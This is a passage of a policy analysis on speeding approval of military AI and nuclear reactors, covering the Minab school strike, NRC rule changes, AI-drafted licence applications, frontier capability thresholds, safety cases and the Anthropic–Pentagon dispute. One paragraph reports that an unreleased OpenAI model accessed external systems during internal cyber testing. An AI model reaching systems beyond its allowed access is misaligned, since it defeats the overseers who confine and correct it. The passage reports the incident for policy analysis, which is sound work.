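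AI may also have protected American crews. In Seck (2026), *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations command, credits an AI tool with saving aircraft. He said that necessity had pushed his service to use the machine learning tools it had available. His impression is weaker evidence than a comparison of losses with and without the tool. If he is right, though, a long approval process would have led to the loss of aircraft and perhaps lives, and supporters of faster approval want officials to count that harm.

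### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The most detailed account of how it happened is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* identifies Bloomberg as the source of the reporting, which relies on unnamed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

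The officials described a chain of errors:

- The military's main intelligence database still listed the site as part of a Revolutionary Guard base. Satellite images showed that builders had walled off the school by 2017.
- An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system with no link to the main database.
- The site went into Maven with its old label and came out among the recommended targets for the first day.
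- Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.
- The order for an overwhelming first day left less time to finalise targets.
- No one from the teams that work to prevent civilian harm reviewed the site.

Hegseth had dismantled most of those teams, cutting several by roughly 90%. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. If a basic review takes half an hour per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would take ten people 50 hours each, or one person more than 12 working weeks. The reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, so commanders could skip them. The officials were unsure whether a review would have caught the mistake.

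Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding weaknesses in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. That may be contractually correct. According to the officials, Maven passed on an error that people had made years earlier, rather than itself mistaking a school for a barracks, and some of its users thought that it was checking for such errors. Testing the accuracy of Maven's image recognition would not have revealed this hazard, but analysing the whole system, including what happens if a database entry is out of date and who would notice, might have.

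It is hard to say how much AI was to blame. The United States has bombed the wrong buildings before because of old maps and databases, including the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The officials may also prefer an explanation that spreads responsibility to Hegseth's staff cuts and a contractor's software. But their account fits the worry that time saved on preparing targets is used to strike more of them instead of checking them better. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

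After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for reasons to reject it. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. Supporters of faster approval can fairly point out that a slow process would have delayed this safeguard too. Critics can answer that a hazard analysis before the war might have led the company to build it sooner.

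Evidence from earlier wars is not reassuring either. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) describes a 2019 raid in Syria during which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. Helicopters attacked it, killing two men and maiming a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the military rejected the claim of civilian harm. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), a version of the same investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi argues that civilian harm in Somalia also rose after the military introduced Maven there in December 2017.

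That timing does not establish that Maven caused the rise, because a military that launches more strikes or loosens its rules will also tend to kill more civilians. Which strikes used Maven is still classified. Shabibi's more cautious claim, that there is no evidence AI reduced civilian harm, is easier to defend. It also weakens any case for faster fielding that relies on the promise of more precise attacks.

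### The American order on nuclear regulation

The argument for faster approval in nuclear power is that electricity is scarce and current rules do more harm than good. President Trump made this argument in Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). According to the order, the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. Trump blames the regulator for trying to protect people from the most remote risks without weighing the harm this does to the country. He wants to raise nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050, and names AI among the industries that need the power.

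The figure of two reactors understates how many the NRC has approved, because it counts only those that came into operation. The NRC licensed several others that companies decided not to build, including two at Turkey Point in Florida. The two that opened, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, received their licences in 2012 and started up in 2023 and 2024, years late and far over budget. Slow licensing can add to such costs, particularly when rules change during construction, but faster licensing would not have prevented most of the problems at Vogtle after 2012.

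Trump ordered the NRC to propose a complete revision of its regulations within nine months and finish it within 18, by November 2026. The commission has missed parts of this schedule but has changed a good deal.

| Subject | What changes | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation doses | the NRC drops the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable | proposed in July 2026 |
| Designs that the energy or defence department has authorised | applicants get an explicit route for reusing the earlier safety evidence | final in October 2026 |
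| Contested licence hearings | fixed tracks of 18, 12 or 6 months | final, for cases that open from 3 December 2026 |
| Advisory committee on reactor safety | it concentrates on reviews that the law requires and on novel issues | due to take effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive |

*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a separate 553-page proposal on how the NRC licenses reactors.

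### Dose limits without ALARA

The American rule "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) is related to the British ALARP duty, but it applies to radiation doses. The current limits are 5 rem a year for a worker and 0.1 rem for a member of the public, and ALARA requires companies to keep doses below these limits where they reasonably can. An average American gets about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources, so the order objects that plants must protect people from radiation below natural levels.

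ALARA follows from the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, which assumes that any dose adds some risk of cancer and that the risk is proportional to the dose. A common estimate is that each rem adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk of fatal cancer. If 100 workers each receive 1 rem a year, a shield that halves their dose avoids a total of 50 rem a year. By that estimate, it prevents 0.025 deaths a year, or one every 40 years, and a company can weigh the price of the shield against that. If very low doses cause no harm, the shield prevents no deaths and the money is wasted.

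The order called LNT unsound and told the commission to reconsider it and consider fixed limits instead. The NRC kept LNT. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the agency found that scientific evidence does not currently support a dose below which radiation is categorically safe. It nevertheless proposed to drop ALARA and use a "graded approach", with stricter measures as doses approach the limit.

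The result disappointed some reformers. Reason's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Ignores Trump's Order To Revise Radiation Exposure Limits* (2026) criticises the NRC for merely removing a term and making changes that would save the industry only $9.53 million a year. It favours the advice of researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, who found little significant evidence of harm from doses below 10 rem received slowly. They recommended keeping the yearly limit for workers at 5 rem and raising the public's fivefold, to 0.5 rem.

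Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that NRC chairman Ho Nieh defended the change by comparing the old rule to a road with a limit of 55 miles per hour and a second rule to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. Nobody, he argued, would know what speed that meant. This is a decent argument against vague rules, and Nieh says designers of small reactors need to know how much shielding to plan for. But drivers already follow a similarly vague rule, since driving at the limit in thick fog can be illegal.

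The speed limit is also a poor comparison as long as the agency accepts LNT. On that model, a worker who received the full 5 rem every year for 20 years would accumulate 100 rem and have an extra 5% chance of dying from cancer. The limit was never meant to be a routine annual dose. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a landmark radiation* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the agency's reply that other standards and industry practice will keep doses far below the limits, partly because working in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that companies would lose an incentive to protect people. In *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (The Daily Record, 2026), he predicts that workers and the public could receive higher doses to save the industry money.

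Both sides are predicting how companies will behave, and records of actual doses would show within a few years which side was right. The limits do not all stay the same, though. Texas Public Radio reports an exception that lets some workers receive higher doses in special circumstances, and Mondaq notes higher thresholds for some public doses and for releases from plants.

### Deadlines and borrowed evidence

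Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on continued operation of existing ones within a year, with caps on fees to enforce the deadlines. To help meet these deadlines, the NRC has changed its hearing rules. Hearings used to wait until the agency's staff had finished their technical review. Now a hearing will start as soon as practicable after the agency accepts an objection for consideration, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). The commission says the safety standards and the test for accepting objections stay the same. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the commission also dropped a plan to limit representation by people who are not lawyers. Objectors may still find it harder to argue about a review that the staff have not finished.

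The rule on reusing safety evidence concerns demonstration reactors that the US energy or defence department has already authorised. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* presents it as an additional way for applicants to demonstrate that a design's safety functions work. Reuse is sensible where the evidence applies to the new reactor, because repeating a good experiment on a fuel rod does not improve safety. However, a demonstration reactor on a remote government site may have a different risk threshold from a power station near a town, and some of its data may be classified.

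Objectors made these points, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC responded by adding a provision reaffirming that its safety standards have not changed, and said it would still review every design independently. It is uncertain how well it can do so, because it has been losing staff and the White House wants to cut almost 200 more jobs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the people leaving were the most experienced and that interns and fellows would replace them. A deadline and a shrinking staff may each be manageable, but together they leave the remaining reviewers less time for each safety question.

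The advisory committee on reactor safety is losing part of its role at the same time. Its 1979 recommendation led to the numerical safety goals. Under the new rule, it could no longer formally recommend that the commission start a rulemaking and expect an answer within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The committee's chairman said the rule reflects its mission. The rule is expected to save about $390,000 a year, which is very little to gain from limiting a body that looks for problems the regulator has missed.

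### Britain's Fingleton review

The British government asked John Fingleton, an economist who used to run the Office of Fair Trading, to lead a taskforce on the regulation of civil and military nuclear sites. The taskforce reached a similar diagnosis in its November 2025 report, which made 47 recommendations. It found that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear power stations, and blamed overlapping regulators, a risk-averse culture and too much attention to process.

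The best-known example is the Hinkley Point C power station, where measures to protect fish will cost about £700 million and, by the taskforce's figures, save a tiny number of salmon. The example supports the complaint that nobody weighs costs sensibly. But it concerns environmental law, not reactor safety, so someone can accept it and still oppose weaker rules on shutdown systems.

The taskforce wanted a single commission to make the final decision when regulators disagree, and clearer guidance on when a risk is low enough under ALARP. In principle, ALARP already rules out grossly disproportionate spending. But nobody is penalised for doing one more safety study, so companies and inspectors can go far beyond what the law requires. Fingleton therefore wanted to apply the duty more sensibly, whereas the NRC proposes to drop the related American principle. Clearer guidance might also help the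 case for AI, since a company with a useful but imperfect model could argue that the model reduces total risk, but it would not supply the missing evidence that the model is reliable.

### Language models that draft licence applications

A reactor application can run to thousands of pages, many of which repeat or reorganise existing information. In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced a tool that uses generative AI to draft the engineering and safety reports for construction permits and operating licences. Engineers are supposed to check and correct the drafts. The reactor builder Westinghouse has worked with Google on AI for designing and building its plants. At the Diablo Canyon power station in California, staff use software from the start-up Atomic Canyon to search the plant's documents, which is less risky than drafting because they can read the originals.

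Most of the published results are about time. In 2026 the US Department of Energy reported that software from another start-up, Everstar, had taken about a day to turn an existing safety analysis into a draft of roughly 200 pages in the NRC's format, and that a team would normally take several weeks. The speed is impressive, but the time needed to produce a correct draft matters more, and a regulator also needs to know how many errors remain after people have checked it.

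Suppose an application contains 50,000 factual statements and a model gets one in 1,000 wrong, making 50 errors. If engineers catch 90% of them, five remain. Most of these will probably be harmless, such as a wrong page reference, but one might be the wrong pressure rating for a valve. Human writers make mistakes too, so however much time the model saves, the fair test would be to give reviewers drafts from the model and from human writers, without saying which is which, and count the errors that remain after review.

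Sofia Guerra, a nuclear software specialist at Adelard, and Heidy Khlaaf argue in *Fission for Algorithms* (AI Now Institute, November 2025) that governments are weakening nuclear regulation to serve the AI industry. They see the fixed deadlines, the use of language models, and the attack on the LNT model of radiation risk and the ALARA principle for limiting doses as part of this effort, and they doubt that an AI race justifies any of it. They also warn that training models on nuclear documents could spread sensitive information.

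Their most important point is that a licence application records a process in which engineers work out what could go wrong. While writing the section on loss of cooling, an engineer may notice that two pumps share a power supply and go back to change the design. A model could produce a convincing section without anyone noticing the problem. The danger is greatest where nobody has done the analysis and the model fills the gap with text from older reactors.

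Developers can reply that their tools draft from analyses engineers have already done, that a person still takes responsibility for the result, and that the regulator still reviews it independently. This reply is convincing for formatting and finding documents, but weaker for the safety argument itself, because checking a fluent draft is a different task from working out the argument, and people who check such drafts all day tend to trust them. Companies could keep most of the savings by using AI for the repetitive parts and requiring engineers to write the hazard analysis themselves, but it is unclear whether they would do so under an 18-month deadline.

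### What has moved the requirements

Supporters of faster approval often cite rivalry, energy, cost and new technology together, as if they all led to the same conclusion. The evidence that these factors changed a requirement is much stronger for some than for others.

Rivalry has the clearest effect in defence, because Hegseth gives the race as his reason for the 30-day target and the waiver board. The nuclear order cites dependence on geopolitical rivals as one of several reasons. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, since the administration favours fewer rules in many fields where there is no race. Still, the language and timing of the defence strategy make it hard to explain without rivalry.

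Energy demand explains much of the timing of the nuclear changes, but less of their content. Nieh said the agency was making its reforms because of urgent demand for electricity from AI, data centres and industrial growth. But the industry had already complained about ALARA for years, and Congress told the NRC in 2024 not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

The industry's main complaint about ALARA was its cost, and supporters of the new rules described the old licensing routes as slow and expensive. The commission's estimates of the savings are small. If all of the $9.53 million a year from the radiation rule went to the country's 94 reactors, each would save about $100,000 a year, but a reactor costs billions to build. Any larger benefit would come from simpler designs and less uncertainty for new reactors, which is much harder to measure.

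Accidents have usually made rules stricter. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island led to the safety goals. After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, the Biden administration built up civilian-protection teams. Hegseth later cut them, which he could do quickly because they rested largely on department policy. Minab has led to new software functions, a long inquiry and demands from Congress, but the published accounts mention no new formal requirement.

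Technical change has led to both new requirements and pressure for faster approval. Machine learning led the British and American defence ministries to ask for new evidence about data, while the rapid release of commercial models gave Hegseth a reason to demand faster approval. Small reactors gave the NRC a reason for clearer shielding rules. The NRC did not change ALARA because of new science. It kept its scientific model of radiation risk and changed the associated duty mostly on a judgement about cost and clarity.

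### Is the link from speed to security shown?

For defence, the claim that slower approval weakens the United States is mostly an assumption. Hegseth's strategy contains no estimate of how fast any rival is moving or what the United States would lose by testing a system for another three months. It claims that America already leads and has combat data that no other military can replicate, but a country in that position has some time to test. The lead might disappear if the department wastes it, but that argument needs evidence.

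Speed matters more for some systems than for others. Software that jams enemy drones can become useless within weeks when the enemy changes frequencies, so a late update may be worthless. A list of fixed buildings to bomb on the first day of a war changes slowly, and there was no comparable reason to rush checking it. The Minab site had been a school for years. An administration that chooses when to start a war can usually spend another week checking its targets, although it may lose the element of surprise.

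Faster decisions would plausibly bring some nuclear reactors into use earlier, and each year of delay has a cost. But companies declined to build reactors that already had licences, so the country's supply of nuclear power also depends on finance, construction and demand. The claim that the removed rules made nobody safer is stronger for duplicated tests than for ALARA, as long as regulators accept that small doses of radiation cause some cancers.

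Some evidence suggests that the approval process itself is wasteful. Lugo and Davis found that American programme offices lack clear instructions for AI, and GAO's auditors described an understaffed responsible-AI office. These findings support clearer guidance and more staff as much as they support waivers. If a programme waits four months for an overworked reviewer, the department could save most of that time by hiring another reviewer, without giving up the review.

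## The AI developers' case for capability thresholds and evaluations

Hegseth's 30-day target for new models assumes that commercial suppliers have already tested them. The largest suppliers do test heavily before release, but they mostly test whether somebody could use the model to cause a disaster, for instance by attacking a power grid or making a biological weapon, rather than whether it is reliable. A company can have good reasons for these tests and still learn very little from them about whether its model will misread a radar picture.

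### Why developers measure abilities

The developer of a general-purpose model can't start from a single use, as a safety engineer does, because customers will use the same model for many purposes, including homework, tax returns and perhaps choosing military targets. Developers of frontier models, the most advanced models, therefore look for the few abilities that could do the most damage if misused. They decide in advance what level of each ability would be too dangerous without extra safeguards, test the model for that ability, and add the safeguards if it reaches that level.

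METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of them. Companies typically test their models during training and before and after deployment, and they expect to revise the policies as they learn more. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes one capability threshold from Google DeepMind, which a model reaches if it could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats, compared with other available means.

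Critics sometimes underrate this reasoning. Nuclear regulators set security requirements for uranium and plutonium by type and quantity, regardless of the owner's plans, because a thief could use the material differently. A model that can write a working cyberattack poses a similar problem, which a hazard analysis of one control room would miss. But a capability evaluation is not evidence that a model is reliable, much as a site's security plan is not evidence that its pumps will start.

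### Astra crosses the Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. Crossing the threshold therefore limited access to the model's cyber abilities but did not stop its release.

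According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company first tested the model without the safeguards that apply to customers. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, against 78.5% for OpenAI's previous best cyber model. On ExploitGym, a second test of the same ability, it scored 42.4% against 30.3%. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the older vulnerabilities in training, so it also built a version of ExploitBench from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. A perfect score also leaves unclear how far the model's ability exceeds what the test measures.

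eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework and restricting its research systems because an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. The company had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Stopping an expensive run is good evidence that OpenAI takes its own rules seriously, but also evidence that the rules it wrote in advance were inadequate when it needed them.

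### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

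The reasoning behind the change is coherent. If the most careful company stops alone, less careful ones will develop the same abilities a few months later, and nobody will be much safer. But a reactor operator can't accept a higher failure probability for its shutdown system just because a rival has built a cheaper plant. The limit applies to every operator, so none gains by ignoring it. A company that sets its own threshold can drop it when it is no longer willing to accept the disadvantage of keeping it.

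Some developers now ask for outside rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes that the company wants mandatory national safety regulation based on capabilities and will support state laws until Congress acts. This partly answers the complaint that developers want to decide for everyone. Some laws already apply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company handles catastrophic risks under a Californian transparency law and "systemic" risks under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) says its own Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the legal requirements.

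### A capability threshold beside a safety integrity level

The two kinds of threshold look alike because both sort systems into levels that require more work as the danger rises. The table compares a SIL 3 shutdown function with OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity.

| | SIL 3 | Critical cyber capability |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers measure | how often a safety function fails when the plant needs it | how well a model can carry out attacks |
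| Unit | failures per demand, between 0.0001 and 0.001 | none for the threshold; the tests behind it give percentages of tasks completed |
| For what use | one function in one plant | no particular use |
| Who sets it | engineers, working from a tolerable accident rate | the developer |
| Who checks it | independent assessors and the regulator | the developer, with outside testers |

The levels also work in opposite directions. An engineer tries to bring a safety function up to SIL 3, and the plant is not allowed to run until the function reaches that level, whereas a developer hopes its model stays below Critical and adds protection if it doesn't.

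Estimating risk from a capability score requires other figures, including how many attacks are attempted and how many the safeguards stop. If criminals made 1,000 serious attempts a year to get attack code from a model, and its safeguards stopped 99% of them, ten would get through. The newer model, succeeding on 42.4% of those, would produce about four working attacks a year, and the older model, at 30.3%, would produce about three. If the safeguards stopped 99.9% of attempts, the newer model would produce about one working attack every two years. In this example, the safeguards matter far more than the difference between the models, and the capability score does not measure them.

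A developer could borrow a measure from SILs, the probability of failure on demand, which applies to a safeguard that must refuse a dangerous request just as it does to a relief valve. The estimate would be harder to trust than a valve's, because attackers search for the requests that get through. Still, a published failure rate for the safeguards, with the method of attack stated, would be more useful to an outside assessor than another capability score.

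The assessor would also want to know that the figures were stable. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 4 September that OpenAI had changed several of Astra's published evaluation results since the launch post the day before. The reasons may be innocent, since companies often correct hurried announcements, but assessors who rely on a number need a record of who changed it and why.

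### The argument over "safety case" and "red-teaming"

Khlaaf and Myers West object to the developers' use of "safety case" as part of a wider safety revisionism. In engineering, a safety case argues that a system meets a limit set beforehand, but in the framework they criticise, Google DeepMind used a safety case to help choose its robustness target. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for "affirmative cases" that a model would not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without defining catastrophe or stating how unlikely it had to be.

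Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar complaint about red-teaming. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. AI developers use the term for prompting a model until it produces something harmful, and then improving its safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West say that the nearest defence method is stress testing, which pushes a system to the edges of its intended use. To stress-test a model that translates intercepted calls, engineers might feed it dialect, static and two people talking at once. Asking the same model for bomb recipes would not show whether it makes translation errors, such as dropping the word "not".

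In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a critique from the University of York, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) are more sympathetic to the developers' aims and object mainly to the timing of their safety arguments. Developers tend to build a model, test it, and then argue that it is safe because the tests found nothing alarming. Aircraft engineers also test their products, but their safety argument rests mostly on decisions they made throughout the design. For a language model, such decisions would include changing its training to limit its knowledge of weapons.

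Feakins and colleagues also found an example in which researchers claimed that a model posed no risk of a novel cyberattack, but supported the claim only with test evidence and didn't argue why that evidence was sufficient. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers wrote poor prompts or gave it the wrong tools. The claim therefore also needs an explanation of why a model that failed the test would fail when a determined attacker used it.

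Advocates of safety cases for AI recommend the method because it has served nuclear power and aviation for decades. The critics also argue that this record is a reason to trust the method only if developers adopt the practices that produced it.

Developers can reasonably reply that they have to decide whether to release a general model before there is any plant or weapon to write a safety case about. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that capability evaluations can be constructive when combined with systematic safety thinking, and Feakins and colleagues credit the evaluation methods with significant rigour. Safety cases, the older method, may also not deserve all their prestige. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, mention that the review of a Royal Air Force Nimrod lost over Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted how safety cases can turn into paperwork. They add that critics find little robust evidence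 that regulating through safety cases works.

The reply does not apply when a company sells the model to a defence ministry for a stated purpose, because a traditional safety case then becomes possible. Developers would lose nothing by calling their version a "capability assessment", and the change would remove much of the confusion.

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal of safety cases for training runs partly answers the complaint about timing. The incident that OpenAI disclosed in August involved an unreleased model, so a safety case written only for release would have come too late. A training run is also a much better subject for a safety case than a general model, because it happens on known computers under known staff, and the company can list the outside systems that the model must not reach. However, Feakins and colleagues warn against separate cases for separate stages. A choice made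 in training can create a hazard that appears only in use, and two teams could each assume that the other had dealt with it.

### How York tries to join the two traditions

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". This closely follows the definition of safety engineers already use, and it ties harm to how the AI is used. Habli argues that hazard analysis is feasible, though challenging, for a model with a specific purpose. It is much harder for a general model, partly because its developers often avoid specifying a purpose.

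Habli and colleagues call the developers' work "upstream" safety because it concerns the model before anyone has chosen a use for it. They call the traditional kind "downstream" safety. Their BIG argument (short for balanced, integrated and grounded) is an outline safety case that contains both, in four linked parts. A language model that helps control room operators find the right emergency procedure can illustrate what each part covers.

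| Part of the argument | What the operator of the plant would have to show |
|---|---|
| Ethics | the people who bear the risk are treated fairly, and staff keep real authority over decisions |
| System safety | if the model finds the wrong procedure, something or someone catches the mistake in time |
| Purpose-specific model | the model passed tests on this plant's procedures, with suitable data |
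| General-purpose model | the original model's dangerous abilities are under control, with evaluations and red-teaming as evidence |

The parts have to inform one another. Habli and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Doctors know that drugs that raise blood pressure are dangerous for patients whose pressure is already high. The developers can therefore penalise the model in training whenever it recommends such a drug for one of these patients, and the results then become evidence in the clinical argument.

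The BIG argument rightly treats the developers' tests as evidence for one part of a larger safety case. A buyer could also use it as a list of what to demand from the supplier. It doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and a nuclear operator could complete three parts of the argument and still depend on an outside company for the fourth. If the company refuses to share what it knows, the operator's safety case will be well organised but incomplete.

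### What a general score says about a military task

The Pentagon relies heavily on tests that vendors supply, according to an article in War on the Rocks from the second half of 2026. The article cites evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps in which, as of 2024, the targeting system Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven has changed since then, but the department has no independent way to measure whether the gap has closed, and vendors' scores in mathematics or coding would not show whether it has.

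The same article says that frontier models hallucinate on roughly 27 to 85% of short factual questions and, when asked about things that don't exist, invent answers up to 94% of the time. These figures come from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which tested 13 models, mostly from 2024, on questions generated from Wikipedia. Several were small models that anyone could download, and these produced the worst results. The 85% is for Qwen2.5-7B and the 94% for Mistral-7B, neither of which was a frontier model.

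The percentages are also based only on the questions a model tried to answer. The last column below, calculated from the other two, shows wrong answers as a share of all questions.

| Model | Declined to answer | Wrong when it answered | Wrong out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 27% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 85% | 73% |

GPT-4o accepted 66% of invented animals, plants and medicines as real. These results were poor for a leading model of the time, but they are about two years out of date.

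*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 test by Artificial Analysis of factual recall in fields such as law, health and engineering, provides more recent figures. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% of questions correctly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals, so it does not mean that 4% of everything the model writes is false.

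Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. The following estimates assume that the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Fable answers more questions correctly, but Carbon might be safer for an intelligence officer, who may act on a wrong answer but will look elsewhere if the model gives none.

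These rates apply only to questions that a model answers from memory. Models do much better when they summarise a document they are given. Bang and colleagues cite a leaderboard from December 2024 on which GPT-4o contradicted or added to its source in 1.5% of summaries, although the same model was wrong on 45% of the Wikipedia questions it attempted. No general error rate carries over to a military task, so the model has to be tested on that task, with the documents, languages and time pressure that its users will have.

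### The Pentagon looks for its own tests

In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, asked companies to provide an "evaluation harness" for AI models. Its partner was the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026) describes the project, named MYSTIC DEPOT. A harness is software that connects to any company's model, gives it tasks, scores the results and reports them in the same way each time. The officials also wanted government benchmarks for unclassified, secret and top secret work.

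The requirements address several of the critics' complaints. The benchmarks should start from what matters for a given mission and break it into measurable tasks. The harness should simulate failing networks and run automated attacks on the model. The journalist Michael Peck reported that officials want to know whether people working with AI do better than either alone. Tests should also be hard to game. ExecutiveGov adds that suppliers must set baselines using open models, which anyone can download and run.

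A common harness would let an office check a new model in days, which is the only realistic way to do any testing within the 30-day target. The buyer would also do the checking instead of the seller. But a benchmark ranks models, and the best of five could still be too unreliable for the job. To decide whether a model is reliable enough, the office needs a maximum error rate taken from the hazard analysis of the system that will contain it, and the published requirements do not include one.

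Companies had until 24 March to respond, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a winner. According to War on the Rocks, no part of the department could yet evaluate generative AI independently at the necessary scale. The testing office that Hegseth cut in 2025 has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 called for standard testing methods and a reserve of outside experts, but it provided no money for assurance and made no office responsible for it.

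### May a supplier limit how the military uses its model?

While the Pentagon did not have enough tests of its own, it was also in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. According to MeriTalk, President Trump had already ordered federal agencies to cut ties with it.

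Anthropic brought two lawsuits, claiming illegal retaliation. The government replied that the designation was lawful and rested on national security concerns. A serious principle supports the government's position: elected governments and the officers who answer to them decide how a country fights. A general also can't plan a campaign that depends on a contractor that may object halfway through. Anyone who thinks AI companies should not choose society's risk thresholds has some reason to be uneasy about Anthropic deciding which missions the military may carry out, even if they like its choices.

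Anthropic's position looks more ordinary from an engineer's point of view, at least for autonomous weapons. Manufacturers routinely state the conditions in which their products work, and an engine maker isn't considered disloyal for specifying a maximum speed. If Claude has not passed tests for selecting and attacking targets on its own, a supplier that says so is doing its job. The engineering argument doesn't support the ban on mass surveillance, which is an ethical limit, because a model might do that reliably. The engine comparison is also imperfect for autonomous weapons, because an engine maker doesn't usually keep the right to forbid higher speeds. It warns the operator, who then has to justify going beyond the evidence.

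The courts have been considering a narrower matter, which is whether the government acted lawfully. They have disagreed:

- On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) recounts. Her preliminary injunction barred the administration from enforcing its ban on Claude.
- On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) notes that it promised a quick review because the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm. For the time being, Anthropic could work for other agencies but not for the Pentagon.
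- On 19 May, two of the three appeal judges questioned whether a court could second-guess the defence secretary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).
- On 28 August, a judge blocked the Pentagon's blacklist. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal.

The August ruling did not end the dispute, because the Washington case was still open as of 28 August. That case concerns a separate designation under a different law, which *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) identifies as a 2018 act on supply chain security in federal purchasing.

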